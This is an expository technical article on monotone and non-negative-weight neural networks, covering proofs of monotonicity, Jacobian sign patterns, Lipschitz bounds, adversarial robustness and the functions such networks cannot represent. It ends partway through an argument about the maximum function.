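# Monotone and non-negative-weight neural networks: what the sign constraint guarantees, what it costs, and how it is used for robustness

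## Monotone functions and non-negative networks

A neural network is monotone if raising one input while the others stay fixed never lowers its output. A bank might want this of a credit model, so that a higher salary can never lower an applicant's score. The simplest way to make a network monotone is to allow no negative weights, and anyone can check the weights by reading them.

Machine-learning security researchers took an interest in monotone networks because an attacker who can only raise the inputs cannot lower the output. Monotonicity also helps a good deal in bounding the output with little computation. These two properties are easily confused with each other and with robustness, but a monotone network can still be easy to attack.

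### The order and the function

A network's input is usually a vector, so "larger" needs a definition. In the componentwise order, x ≤ y when every coordinate of x is at most the same coordinate of y. For example, (1, 2) ≤ (3, 2), but (1, 3) and (2, 0) are not comparable, since the first is smaller in one coordinate and larger in the other. Comparable pairs become rare as the number of coordinates grows. Two uniformly random points in a d-dimensional cube are comparable with probability 2^(1−d), which is 1 in 512 for ten coordinates.

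A function f is monotone if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Papers on these networks mostly use the word this way, for non-decreasing functions, though mathematicians also use it for non-increasing ones. If the output should fall as some input rises, one feeds in the negative of that input. A constant function is monotone, and a function with several outputs is monotone when each output is. If only some inputs have a known direction, the function can be partially monotone, meaning monotone in those inputs and unrestricted in the rest.

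Some authors define monotonicity one coordinate at a time. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019), for example, requires that f never decrease when one input increases and the others stay fixed. On the whole space or on a box, this is equivalent to requiring f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y in every coordinate, because one can get from x to y by raising one coordinate at a time. For example, one can go from (1, 2) to (3, 2) and then to (3, 5). If two inputs are incomparable, meaning each is larger than the other in some coordinate, monotonicity does not determine which output is larger.

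### The network and the proof

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum. If h is the vector entering a layer, the layer computes σ(Wh + b), where W is the matrix of weights, b is the vector of biases, and σ is the activation, applied to each coordinate separately. The last layer often has no activation. Training adjusts W and b to fit data.

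Two common activations are the ReLU, max(0, z), and the threshold activation, which is 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Both are non-decreasing, as is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that early networks used.

A non-negative network has non-decreasing activations and no negative weights, though its biases may be negative. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) and several other papers call these networks "monotone networks". The term is more useful when it covers any network that computes a monotone function, because some of those networks have negative weights.

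Every non-negative network is monotone. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) gives a short proof for networks with one input, and the same proof works for networks with many inputs.

1. Every entry of W(y − x) is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so Wx ≤ Wy, and adding the same b to both sides gives Wx + b ≤ Wy + b.
2. Since σ never decreases, σ(Wx + b) ≤ σ(Wy + b).
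3. These ordered vectors are the inputs to the next layer, so the same two steps apply there, and so on up to the output.

For example, suppose a network has two ReLU neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) and h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output f = h₁ + 2h₂ − 5. At (1, 1), the neurons give 0 and 3, so f = 1. If the first input rises to 2, they give 1 and 6, so f = 8. Increasing either input never lowers f, whatever the starting point.

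All three biases in that example are negative, but the network is still monotone because a bias adds the same amount to both sides of the inequality in step 1. The bias determines where a neuron switches on. If the biases had to be non-negative too, and the inputs were between 0 and 1, every ReLU would receive a non-negative number and pass it on unchanged, so the whole network would reduce to a linear function plus a constant. Threshold neurons would output 1 for every input.

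Ordinary training can make weights negative, so the sign constraint has to be enforced separately. The usual method is to train an unconstrained number and use its square, absolute value or exponential as the weight. A cruder method, which appears in *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020), resets negative weights to zero after each update.

Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary for monotonicity. A network that multiplies its input x by −1 in one layer and by −1 again in the next computes x, which is monotone.

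The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) note in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that a differentiable function on a convex domain is monotone if and only if its Jacobian has no negative entry anywhere in that domain.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse with it

*Convexity.* A function is convex when the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Neither convexity nor monotonicity implies the other, since x² is convex on the real line but not monotone, and √x is monotone but not convex. The two are easy to confuse because non-negative weights are used to obtain both, and a non-negative network with ReLU activations is both convex and monotone. In one dimension, a differentiable function is convex exactly when its derivative is monotone.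 Bahmani uses this fact to model soft tissue, where theory requires certain energy functions to be convex. He trains a monotone network to represent their derivatives, which are needed to calculate stress.

The sign restriction applies to the weights, so the output can still be negative. For example, the small network above outputs −5 at (0, 0). Conversely, x² is never negative, but it is not monotone.

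A monotone function need not be smooth, in the sense of having low sensitivity, because monotonicity fixes the direction of a response but does not limit its size. A small change in input can therefore still change a monotone model's output a lot. The function f(x) = 1000x is monotone, and a change of 0.001 in its input changes its output by 1. A threshold neuron is also monotone, and its output jumps at the threshold. Low sensitivity does not imply monotonicity either, since the sine function never changes faster than its input but rises and falls forever.

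The term *monotone operator* refers to a different condition. A map F from a space to itself is a monotone operator when the inner product of F(x) − F(y) with x − y is at least 0 for all x and y, so the output never moves against the overall direction of the input's movement. For functions of one variable, this is the same as being non-decreasing, but in two dimensions neither condition implies the other. A quarter turn, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁), is a monotone operator because the inner product is always 0, but it does not preserve the componentwise order, since raising x₂ lowers the first output. Swapping the two coordinates preserves that order but is not a monotone operator, since it turns a movement of (1, −1) into (−1, 1), which gives an inner product of −2. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, points out that "monotone operator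 equilibrium networks" are monotone in this operator sense. They were designed so that a network defined by a fixed point would have a well-behaved solution, not to preserve order between inputs and outputs.

### Attacks and proofs

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often in a way a person would not notice. A threat model specifies which inputs the attacker can change, by how much, and what they know about the model. A certificate is a proof that some property holds for every input in a stated set. Surviving a thousand attacks does not amount to a certificate, because the next attack might work. Alavi and colleagues use the word in the same sense for control systems, where a certificate proves that a system can never reach an unsafe state.

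The protection monotonicity gives depends heavily on the threat model. If the attacker can only raise inputs, the altered input is comparable with the original and the output cannot fall. If the attacker can move each pixel of an image up or down, the altered input will almost always be incomparable with the original, and the output may rise or fall. The output still lies between the outputs for two extreme images, one with every pixel as low as the attacker can make it and one with every pixel as high. These bounds are exact and take little compute, but they give the defender very little protection when they are far apart, as they are for f(x) = 1000x.

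### Why people wanted it

The first work on the subject was *The application of monotonicity constraints to the back propagation neural network training* (Archer and Wang, 1990), a working paper from McMaster University's business faculty. It aimed to classify things like creditworthiness from small, noisy samples, not to defend against attackers. An ordinary network drew boundaries of unpredictable shape, and common knowledge (more income and more assets are better, other things being equal) seemed a reasonable way to constrain them.

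Archer and Wang's algorithm allowed negative weights. For each input, they multiplied the weights along each path to the output and added up the products, scaling negative products by the sigmoid's maximum slope and positive products by a lower bound on its slope. If every total was at least 0, the network was monotone. When a training step would have broken this condition, they took a smaller step. They published a version in the journal *Decision Sciences* in January 1993. Tan describes that version as requiring non-negative weights, which is stricter than the 1990 scheme.

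In the same year, Kay and Ungar (1993) arrived at a sign constraint from a different problem. *Deriving Monotonic Function Envelopes from Observations* models physical systems about which an engineer knows only facts like "outflow from a tank rises with pressure". They used one hidden layer of sigmoids and required the product of the two weights on every path from an input to the output to be non-negative. This allows two negative weights in a row, but any such network can be rewritten with non-negative weights. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), one can flip both signs and absorb the leftover constant into a bias. They tested the method on a small plastic tank with a hole drilled in the bottom, and all their measurements of the falling water level lay inside the predicted band.

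Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, added a penalty to the training objective whenever the network broke the expected order on sampled pairs of inputs. On 666 credit card applications, test error was 21.8%, against 23.4% for an ordinary network trained with early stopping and 23.7% for a linear model. The penalty reduced their measure of order violations by a factor of about 250, but not to zero. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call this soft monotonicity, whereas hard monotonicity is guaranteed by the architecture. They caution that a penalty on sample points may not ensure monotonicity far from the data.

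Soon afterwards Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, used sign-constrained weights to enforce monotonicity exactly, and predicted corporate bond ratings from ten financial ratios. His best monotonic network had a test error of 3.43, against 3.77 for the best ordinary network with early stopping and 4.09 for a linear model. He believed his was the first academic model to enforce monotonicity exactly, though Kay and Ungar's constraint had already done so. Both experiments used small datasets whose owners had hidden what the features meant, so the researchers had to infer the directions from a linear fit. The results are decent evidence that the constraint curbs overfitting when data are scarce and the true function is roughly monotone, but they provide little evidence about large problems.

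Credit scoring remains the main commercial use. The credit bureau Equifax has a neural network with monotonic restrictions, which Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in practice*, describes as working by "eliminating negative paths". Monotone models are attractive because they are easier to explain. As Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue, one can tell in which direction a single feature changes the result without knowing the values of the others. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) calls the resulting model "fully explainable", which seems too strong because the size of each feature's effect can still depend on the values of the others.

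Tan treats strict monotonicity in every input as a normative choice, not a regulatory mandate. Under US rules published by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a credit scoring system that considers age must not assign a negative value to the age of elderly applicants as a class. This rule fixes the sign of one effect but does not require a monotone score. Tan adds that lenders can already get the guarantee without a neural network, by feeding monotone summaries of a borrower's history into decision-tree models with the same kind of constraint.

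Monotone relationships are also expected outside finance. Larger houses usually cost more, and Daniels and Feelders used house prices to show how to build such knowledge into trees and networks. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) gives the example that a higher dose should not lower predicted toxicity. In traffic networks and some biological systems, the dynamics themselves are monotone, so a larger state now leads to a larger state later.

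Security researchers later took up monotonicity, notably for malware detection, where an attacker can often add content to a program more easily than remove it. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) treats monotonicity itself as a security property and studies how hard it is to check. For ReLU networks with weights of any sign, the problem is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case unless P = NP. If all the weights are non-negative, the network is guaranteed to be monotone, so checking their signs is enough.

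## What the signs of the weights say about the Jacobian

The proof in the last section compared two inputs and carried the inequality through the network layer by layer. We can also prove the result with derivatives, which takes a little more algebra but shows how a negative weight can break monotonicity, which negative weights don't, and how steep a non-negative network can be.

### A sum over paths

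Take a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L. Hidden layer k computes z_k = W_k h_(k−1) + b_k and passes on h_k = σ(z_k), starting from h₀ = x, and the output is W_L h_(L−1) + b_L. As Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez show, the derivative of one neuron with respect to one of the numbers it receives is the slope of the activation times the weight. For a whole layer this gives D_k W_k, where D_k is a diagonal matrix holding the activation slopes σ′(z_k). The chain rule then multiplies the layers together:

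J(x) = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁

*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out that only the D matrices depend on x. Changing the input can therefore change the Jacobian only through the activation slopes. The biases affect the Jacobian only by helping determine the point at which each slope is evaluated.

Multiplying out the matrices turns each entry of J into a sum over paths. A path from input j to output i passes through one neuron in each hidden layer. It contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the neurons it passes through. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, there are 10,000 paths between each input and each output.

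A non-decreasing activation never has a negative slope, so only the weights can make a path's contribution negative. If no weight is negative, every path's contribution is non-negative, and so is the entry of J that sums them. The contributions cannot cancel, so the entry is zero only when every path contains a zero weight or a neuron with zero slope.

Skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, add shorter paths from input to output. The network in *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) feeds the original input into every layer through a second non-negative matrix, and every derivative of the output is still at least 0.

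The relevant signs are those of the matrices the network multiplies by. If the network uses the absolute values of its stored weights, as in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026), a stored weight of −3 acts as 3.

### A two-layer example

Let the network have two inputs, two ReLU units, no biases, and weights W₁ = [[1, 2], [3, 0]] and W₂ = [2, 1]. The hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 3x₁), and the output is f = 2h₁ + h₂. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive (the unit is active) and slope 0 when its input is negative, so the Jacobian depends only on which units are active. In the last column, the second output weight is −1 instead of 1.

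| Active units | Example input | J with W₂ = [2, 1] | J with W₂ = [2, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | [5, 4] | [−1, 4] |
| First only | (−1, 1) | [2, 4] | [2, 4] |
| Second only | (1, −1) | [3, 0] | [−3, 0] |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |

Two paths lead from x₁ to the output. When both units are active and W₂ = [2, 1], the paths contribute 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 1 = 3 to the derivative, for a total of 5. With W₂ = [2, −1], the second path contributes −3 and the total is −1.

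The effect of x₁ now depends on where the input is. If x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the output goes from 2 to 4 to 3. No path from x₂ to the output uses the negative weight, so the network is still monotone in x₂, which makes it partially monotone.

*Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (Meyer, Coogan and Arcak, 2018) calls a matrix of derivatives sign-stable over a set if none of its entries changes sign there. The altered network's Jacobian is sign-stable on each side of the line x₁ = 0, though not over the whole plane, so the direction of x₁'s effect is known on each side.

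### From slopes back to order

A differentiable function is monotone exactly when its Jacobian has no negative entry, but a ReLU network is not differentiable at its kinks. In the example, the kinks lie along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 0.

The result extends to Lipschitz functions. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that the output never moves more than K times as far as the input. Every ReLU network is Lipschitz. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of zero volume. A Lipschitz function is monotone if and only if its Jacobian is non-negative almost everywhere.

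*Inferring Multidimensional Rates of Aging from Cross-Sectional Data* (2018) gives a short proof by contradiction that a monotone function has no negative partial derivatives wherever they exist. If the derivative of output i with respect to input j were negative at some point, raising input j slightly would lower output i, and the function would not be monotone.

For the other direction, suppose the Jacobian J is non-negative almost everywhere and x ≤ y. The change in f along the straight line from x to y is the integral of J times y − x. Both factors are non-negative, so f(x) ≤ f(y). If the line runs along a kink, where J is undefined, the same argument works on almost every nearby parallel line, because those lines meet the kinks in a set of zero length. The inequality then holds on the original line too, because f is continuous.

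The Lipschitz condition matters because without it a function can decrease even if its slope is never negative where it exists. For example, a function that is 1 below zero and 0 from zero upwards has slope 0 everywhere except at the jump. The Jacobian therefore can't show that a network of threshold neurons is monotone, and the layer-by-layer proof is needed instead.

Researchers also use this link to test unconstrained networks. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) describes a test on a network that predicts income level from census data. At a kink, the method uses the Clarke Jacobian, the set of all weighted averages of the Jacobians found arbitrarily close by. For a single ReLU at zero, this is every slope from 0 to 1. The method bounds the Clarke Jacobian over a region around each of 100 test examples. A positive lower bound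 on the entry for a feature proves that the output rises with that feature throughout the region. The trained models had little monotonicity in capital gains or losses, although one would expect larger gains to go with a higher income.

### Harmless negative weights

For a single layer with an ordinary activation, non-negative weights are necessary as well as sufficient. This stops being true once there are two layers. Consider

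f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 1).

The slope is 0 below zero, 1 between 0 and 1, and 0.5 above 1, so the function is monotone even though one output weight is −0.5. The negative path is active only when x > 1, where the positive path is also active and contributes a slope twice as large in magnitude.

*Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Gao and Pajic, 2020) gives an even simpler case. One unit computes y = max(x, 1), and the next computes max(−y, 1). Since −y is never above −1, the output is always 1. A non-negative network could also compute this constant, but no non-negative ReLU network can compute the function f above. Such networks compute only convex functions, and f is not convex because its slope falls from 1 to 0.5. The sign constraint therefore excludes some monotone functions as well as the non-monotone ones.

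If the signs of the weights aren't enough to show that f is monotone, one has to compare the sizes of the weights and work out which units can be active together. This is easy with two units, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. When every weight is non-negative and every activation function is non-decreasing, f is monotone whatever the sizes of the weights, so no combinations need to be checked.

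### Other sign patterns

Sometimes the output should fall as an input rises. In *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), a network models a particle's internal energy, which increases with entropy and decreases with volume. The network uses a scheme by Runje and Shankaranarayana, which *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises. The designer gives each input an indicator, here +1 for entropy and −1 for volume, and the first layer's weights take the matching signs. Each path from volume then has one negative weight followed by non-negative ones, so no path contributes a positive amount to the derivative. Feeding in minus the volume and keeping all the weights non-negative would have the same effect.

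Hidden units can change sign too. Flipping a unit means reversing the signs of its bias and of every weight into and out of it. Each path through the unit changes sign twice, so its overall sign stays the same and the network remains monotone.

How flipping a unit affects the network's function depends on the activation. Flipping a tanh unit leaves the function unchanged because tanh is odd (tanh(−z) = −tanh(z)). Flipping a sigmoid unit also preserves the function if the next layer's biases are corrected, as in Kay and Ungar's work. Flipping a ReLU unit changes the function because it replaces max(0, z) with min(0, z), which is also non-decreasing but is constant for positive z instead of negative z.

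Flipping the sign of every unit in a hidden layer of a non-negative network makes the weight matrices immediately before and after that layer non-positive. Sartor and colleagues note more generally that a network stays monotone if an even number of its layers have non-positive weights. They use this to build ReLU networks that can approximate every monotone function, which non-negative ReLU networks cannot do.

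All these patterns follow one rule. Every input, hidden unit and output has a label of +1 or −1, and each weight is either zero or has the sign of the product of the labels at its two ends. When the weight signs along a path with no zero weights are multiplied, each hidden unit's label appears twice and cancels, leaving the product of the input's and output's labels. All such paths between the same input and output therefore have the same sign.

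Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025) study this condition in *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, using tools from the physics of disordered magnets, where flipping a label is called a "gauge transformation". A valid labelling exists exactly when every closed loop in the network, ignoring the direction of the connections, has an even number of negative weights. In the altered example, the loop from x₁ through h₁ to the output and back through h₂ to x₁ has one negative weight, so no labelling works.

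When no labelling is valid, frustration measures how close the best one comes. It is the smallest share of the total absolute weight that has the wrong sign under any labelling. The altered example's weights have absolute values 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the best labelling leaves only the −1 wrong, so its frustration is 1/9, or about 0.11.

Wendin and colleagues estimated the frustration of seven pretrained image classifiers, including versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, at around 0.4, compared with about 0.5 for random weights. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so they used a greedy search from 80 starting points. When they changed images in the direction of the best labelling, the trained networks were much closer to monotone than networks with random weights. On a scale from 0 (no monotonicity) to 0.5 (exact monotonicity), the trained networks scored between 0.1 and 0.25, and the random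 ones almost never scored above 0.05. The tendency quickly disappeared in other directions. A frustration of 0.4 is still far from a valid sign pattern, so a designer who wants one has to impose it.

### Components that break the guarantee

The path argument holds only if every operation between the weight matrices is non-decreasing. Max pooling and average pooling, which replace a group of numbers with their maximum or mean, meet this condition, but several other standard components do not.

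GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to the ReLU that are common in modern networks. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU (also known as swish) multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. GELU has a negative slope for z below about −0.75, and SiLU for z below about −1.28. For example, raising z from −3 to −0.75 lowers GELU's output from −0.004 to −0.17. GELU's slope is never below about −0.13 and SiLU's is never below about −0.10, so violations of monotonicity may be small, but non-negative weights no longer guarantee that the network is monotone. Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a safe replacement because it is smooth and always increasing.

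After training, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each number, divides by a fixed standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. This is a linear function whose slope has the sign of the scale, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the scale stays positive. Wendin and colleagues count normalisation among the non-decreasing operations, which is correct only if the scale is non-negative. Wang and colleagues added batch normalisation to non-negative networks to loosen the constraint during training, and reported occasional violations of monotonicity as a result. Requiring a non-negative scale would restore the guarantee.

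Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each one and divides by their standard deviation. Softmax turns a vector of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In both cases, raising one input coordinate lowers other output coordinates, and no choice of weight signs can prevent this.

Adding the same constant to every coordinate of the input doesn't change the output of either function. Suppose a function g with this property is monotone, and take any two vectors u and v. For a large enough constant c, u is at most v + c in every coordinate, so g(u) ≤ g(v + c) = g(v). Swapping u and v gives g(v) ≤ g(u). Therefore g(u) = g(v) for all u and v, so g is constant.

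In a classifier, monotone scores do not ensure monotone probabilities. If a change to the input raises the scores of both classes but raises the second more, the probability of the first class falls. A two-class detector can avoid this problem by passing a single score through a sigmoid.

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, outputs a weighted average of values, with weights computed by a softmax. Raising a small value can lower the output, because it can also give that value more weight at the expense of larger ones. With two one-dimensional tokens equal to 5 and 0, a query fixed at 1, and key and value weights of 1, the output is 4.97. Raising the second token from 0 to 1 lowers the output to 4.93, even though every weight is positive.

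### What the signs add about size

As the function 1000x showed, the signs of the weights alone don't limit the size of the Jacobian. Requiring non-negative weights can make a network more sensitive, because the contributions of different paths to the derivative can't cancel. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, all with slope 1, and every weight has size 0.1. Each path from an input to an output contributes 0.001 in size to the derivative. The 10,000 paths add up to 10 if all the weights are positive, but typically to only about 0.1 in size if the signs are random.

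What non-negative weights do provide is a simple upper bound in terms of the weights. Suppose the activation slopes all lie between 0 and 1, as they do for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. Replacing every slope with 1 can only increase each path's contribution, so entry by entry,

0 ≤ J(x) ≤ W_L W_(L−1) ⋯ W₁.

The right-hand side is the Jacobian of the linear network that remains if one removes all the activations.

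This leads to a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the smallest K that works in the definition above. For a continuously differentiable function on a closed, bounded, convex set, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the gradient, as *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) notes. For a network with several outputs, the spectral norm of the Jacobian replaces the norm of the gradient. It is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

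The standard bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives for any 1-Lipschitz activation. The bound is often loose because it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction the next layer stretches most.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, proved that a network with non-negative weights has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W_L ⋯ W₁‖, which is never larger than the product of the separate norms, ‖W_L‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖. For differentiable activations, this follows from the entry-by-entry bound on J, because increasing the entries of a non-negative matrix never reduces its spectral norm. Their proof does not require differentiability and also covers several other norms.

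In the two-layer example with W₂ = [2, 1], the product of the layer norms is 7.28, while the norm of the product of the weight matrices is √(5² + 4²) = 6.40. The smaller value is the exact Lipschitz constant, since the Jacobian equals [5, 4] wherever both units are active. The norm of the matrix product is also the exact constant for every other non-negative ReLU network on the whole input space, because sufficiently large inputs activate every unit that has a positive path from an input. For general networks, computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

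The improvement over the standard bound depends on the weights. If all the weights in every layer are equal, the two bounds coincide.

The formula fails for weights of mixed sign. With W₂ = [2, −1], the product W₂W₁ is [−1, 4], whose norm is 4.12. But when only the first unit is active, the Jacobian is [2, 4], with norm 4.47. Switching off the second unit removes a negative path and makes the network steeper. Combettes and Pesquet show that replacing every weight with its absolute value before multiplying still gives a valid bound. Here the bound is again 6.40, well above the true 4.47, because taking absolute values removes all cancellation.

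The activation must also act on each coordinate separately. Combettes and Pesquet constructed a two-layer network with strictly positive weights whose activation mixes its two coordinates, applies tanh and mixes them again. The norm of the weight product was 54.72, but a small change to one input moved the output 58.18 times as far. The mixing matrix has a negative entry, which reintroduces the negative paths that the positive weights had excluded.

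In *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, Ana-Antonia Neacșu (2023) used the bound to train non-negative networks that recognise hand gestures from the electrical activity of forearm muscles. She required ‖W_L ⋯ W₁‖ to stay below a chosen limit. After each update, the algorithm moved one layer's weights to the nearest values that satisfied both non-negativity and this limit, holding the other layers fixed.

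On a dataset with seven gestures, Neacșu's tightest method reached 95% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant of 0.95. Under one alternative set of constraints, a network with the same accuracy had a constant of about 139,000. For the attack tests, she used a network with 92.95% accuracy and a constant of 0.87, while the best conventionally trained network had 99.78% accuracy on unaltered data. She concludes that robustness need not sacrifice accuracy, but the difference of almost seven percentage points is a substantial loss. Training also took longer, because the exact method computes a singular value decomposition at every iteration.

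A classifier's Lipschitz constant matters for robustness only relative to the gap between its top two scores, so a small constant does not by itself make the classifier robust. Dividing all the final scores by 10 divides both the constant and the gap by 10 and leaves every classification unchanged, including those of altered inputs. If the constant is K and an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 K r, so the predicted class cannot change if the gap is larger than that.

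## Functions that non-negative networks cannot represent

Ordinary neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to within any chosen error. Non-negative networks lack this ability. They cannot closely approximate a function that falls as an input rises, and they also cannot closely approximate many monotone functions. Which monotone functions are out of reach depends on the activation and the number of layers. In each case below, comparing a function's values at a few points proves that the network cannot approximate it closely and shows how large the error must be.

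### Functions that are not monotone

The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, extended XOR to the whole unit square with the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and proved that no non-negative network can approximate it.

No monotone function approximates XOR better than the constant function 1/2, which has an error of 1/2 at every corner of the square. To see why, suppose a monotone function F is within ε of XOR at (1, 0), where XOR is 1, and at (1, 1), where XOR is 0. Then F(1, 0) ≥ 1 − ε and F(1, 1) ≤ ε. Since (1, 0) ≤ (1, 1), monotonicity gives F(1, 0) ≤ F(1, 1), so 1 − ε ≤ ε and ε is at least 1/2. This proof uses only monotonicity, so it applies to every monotone network, whatever its weights.

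A single negative weight is enough to represent XOR. The network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals XOR on all four binary inputs.

Wang and colleagues use XOR to explain why brains have inhibitory connections, which act as negative weights. Jellyfish have only excitatory connections and can still feed and escape. But a deer might need to eat green curved leaves and red straight ones while avoiding green straight leaves and red curved ones. This choice is an XOR of color and shape, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such decisions require inhibition, assuming that no neuron's response falls when its input rises.

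The same reasoning determines the shape of a monotone classifier's decision regions. Suppose the classifier accepts an input x when its score f(x) is at least a threshold t. If it accepts x, it must also accept every y with x ≤ y. The accepted region therefore contains everything above each of its points, and the rejected region contains everything below each of its points. Wang and colleagues derive three restrictions from this.

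With two inputs, the boundary between a non-negative network's classes cannot slope upwards. For example, the network cannot accept exactly the points with x₁ > x₂, because it would have to accept (2, 1) and reject (2, 3), and increasing an input cannot turn an accepted point into a rejected one.

In a monotone classifier, neither class can form a region surrounded by the other. If an accepted region were surrounded, raising an input from inside it would eventually lead to a rejected point, which monotonicity forbids. A monotone classifier therefore can't label a body temperature healthy only when it lies between two limits.

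If the possible inputs fill a box or the whole space, neither class can consist of separate pieces. When the classifier accepts two points, it also accepts the point formed by taking the larger value in each coordinate, because that point is above both. It also accepts everything on the straight lines from the two points to this third one, so the two points are connected. XOR breaks this rule because it accepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) but rejects (1, 1).

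These restrictions hold for a single score and a single threshold. Wang and colleagues write that they extend easily to several classes, but this is wrong if the network has one output per class and the largest output wins. Take the outputs A = x₁ + x₂ and B = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 1/2, which need no negative weights. At (0, 0) they are 0 and 1/2, so B wins. At (1, 0) and (0, 1) they are 1 and 1/2, so A wins. At (1, 1) they are 2 and 5/2, so B wins again, and the classifier therefore computes XOR. This is possible because choosing the larger output is equivalent to checking the sign of A − B, where B has a weight of −1.

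### Monotone functions that are not convex

XOR is not monotone, so someone who wants a monotone model does not need it. The next limit is more serious because it excludes monotone functions that people often want.

The cause is that non-negative ReLU networks are convex. The inputs are linear functions, which are convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and adding a bias doesn't change that. The maximum of a convex function and 0 is also convex, so applying a ReLU preserves convexity. Every layer therefore outputs convex functions of the inputs, whatever the network's depth or width.

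The same is true of any activation that is both convex and non-decreasing because, as Sartor and colleagues note, composing such functions preserves both properties. Igel (2023), in *Smooth Monotonic Networks*, points out that this includes the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, and the usual form of the ELU, which is e^z − 1 below zero and z above it. It also includes softplus, so smoothing the ReLU's kink doesn't help.

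Mikulincer and Reichman give the square root on [0, 1] as an example of a monotone function that these networks miss, and state an error of 1/8. Three points are enough to derive this number. Since 1/4 lies a quarter of the way from 0 to 1, a convex function N satisfies

N(1/4) ≤ (3/4) N(0) + (1/4) N(1).

A non-negative ReLU network N is convex, so N(1/4) ≤ (3/4)N(0) + (1/4)N(1). If N is within ε of the square root at 0, 1/4 and 1, where the square roots are 0, 1/2 and 1, then the left side is at least 1/2 − ε and the right side is at most (3/4)ε + (1/4)(1 + ε) = 1/4 + ε. So ε is at least 1/8. The straight line x + 1/8 is within 1/8 of the square root everywhere on [0, 1], so no non-negative ReLU network has a smaller maximum error on this interval than that line, however many units it has.

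The limit rules out diminishing returns. If a model's output is convex in income, each extra thousand dollars must add at least as much to the output as the thousand before it, so the output can't level off once it has started to rise.

A final sigmoid bounds the output by turning the score into a probability, but it doesn't change the shape of the decision regions. When the score is convex, the rejected region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants only if their income and savings are both at least 1, in suitable units. It rejects (3, 0) and (0, 3) but accepts (1.5, 1.5), which is halfway between them. No non-negative ReLU network with a single score can implement this rule, although it is monotone.

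### The maximum

Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that no non-negative ReLU network of any depth can compute the maximum of two numbers, or even approximate it arbitrarily well. The maximum is both monotone and convex, so neither of the earlier limits excludes it. An ordinary network computes it with one ReLU, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

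This follows from writing each entry of the Jacobian as a sum over paths through the network. Raising an input to a non-negative network never lowers the value entering any ReLU, so it can switch units on but never off. A path contributes to the sum only when all its units are on, and its contribution is never negative. Raising the inputs therefore never decreases any entry of the Jacobian.

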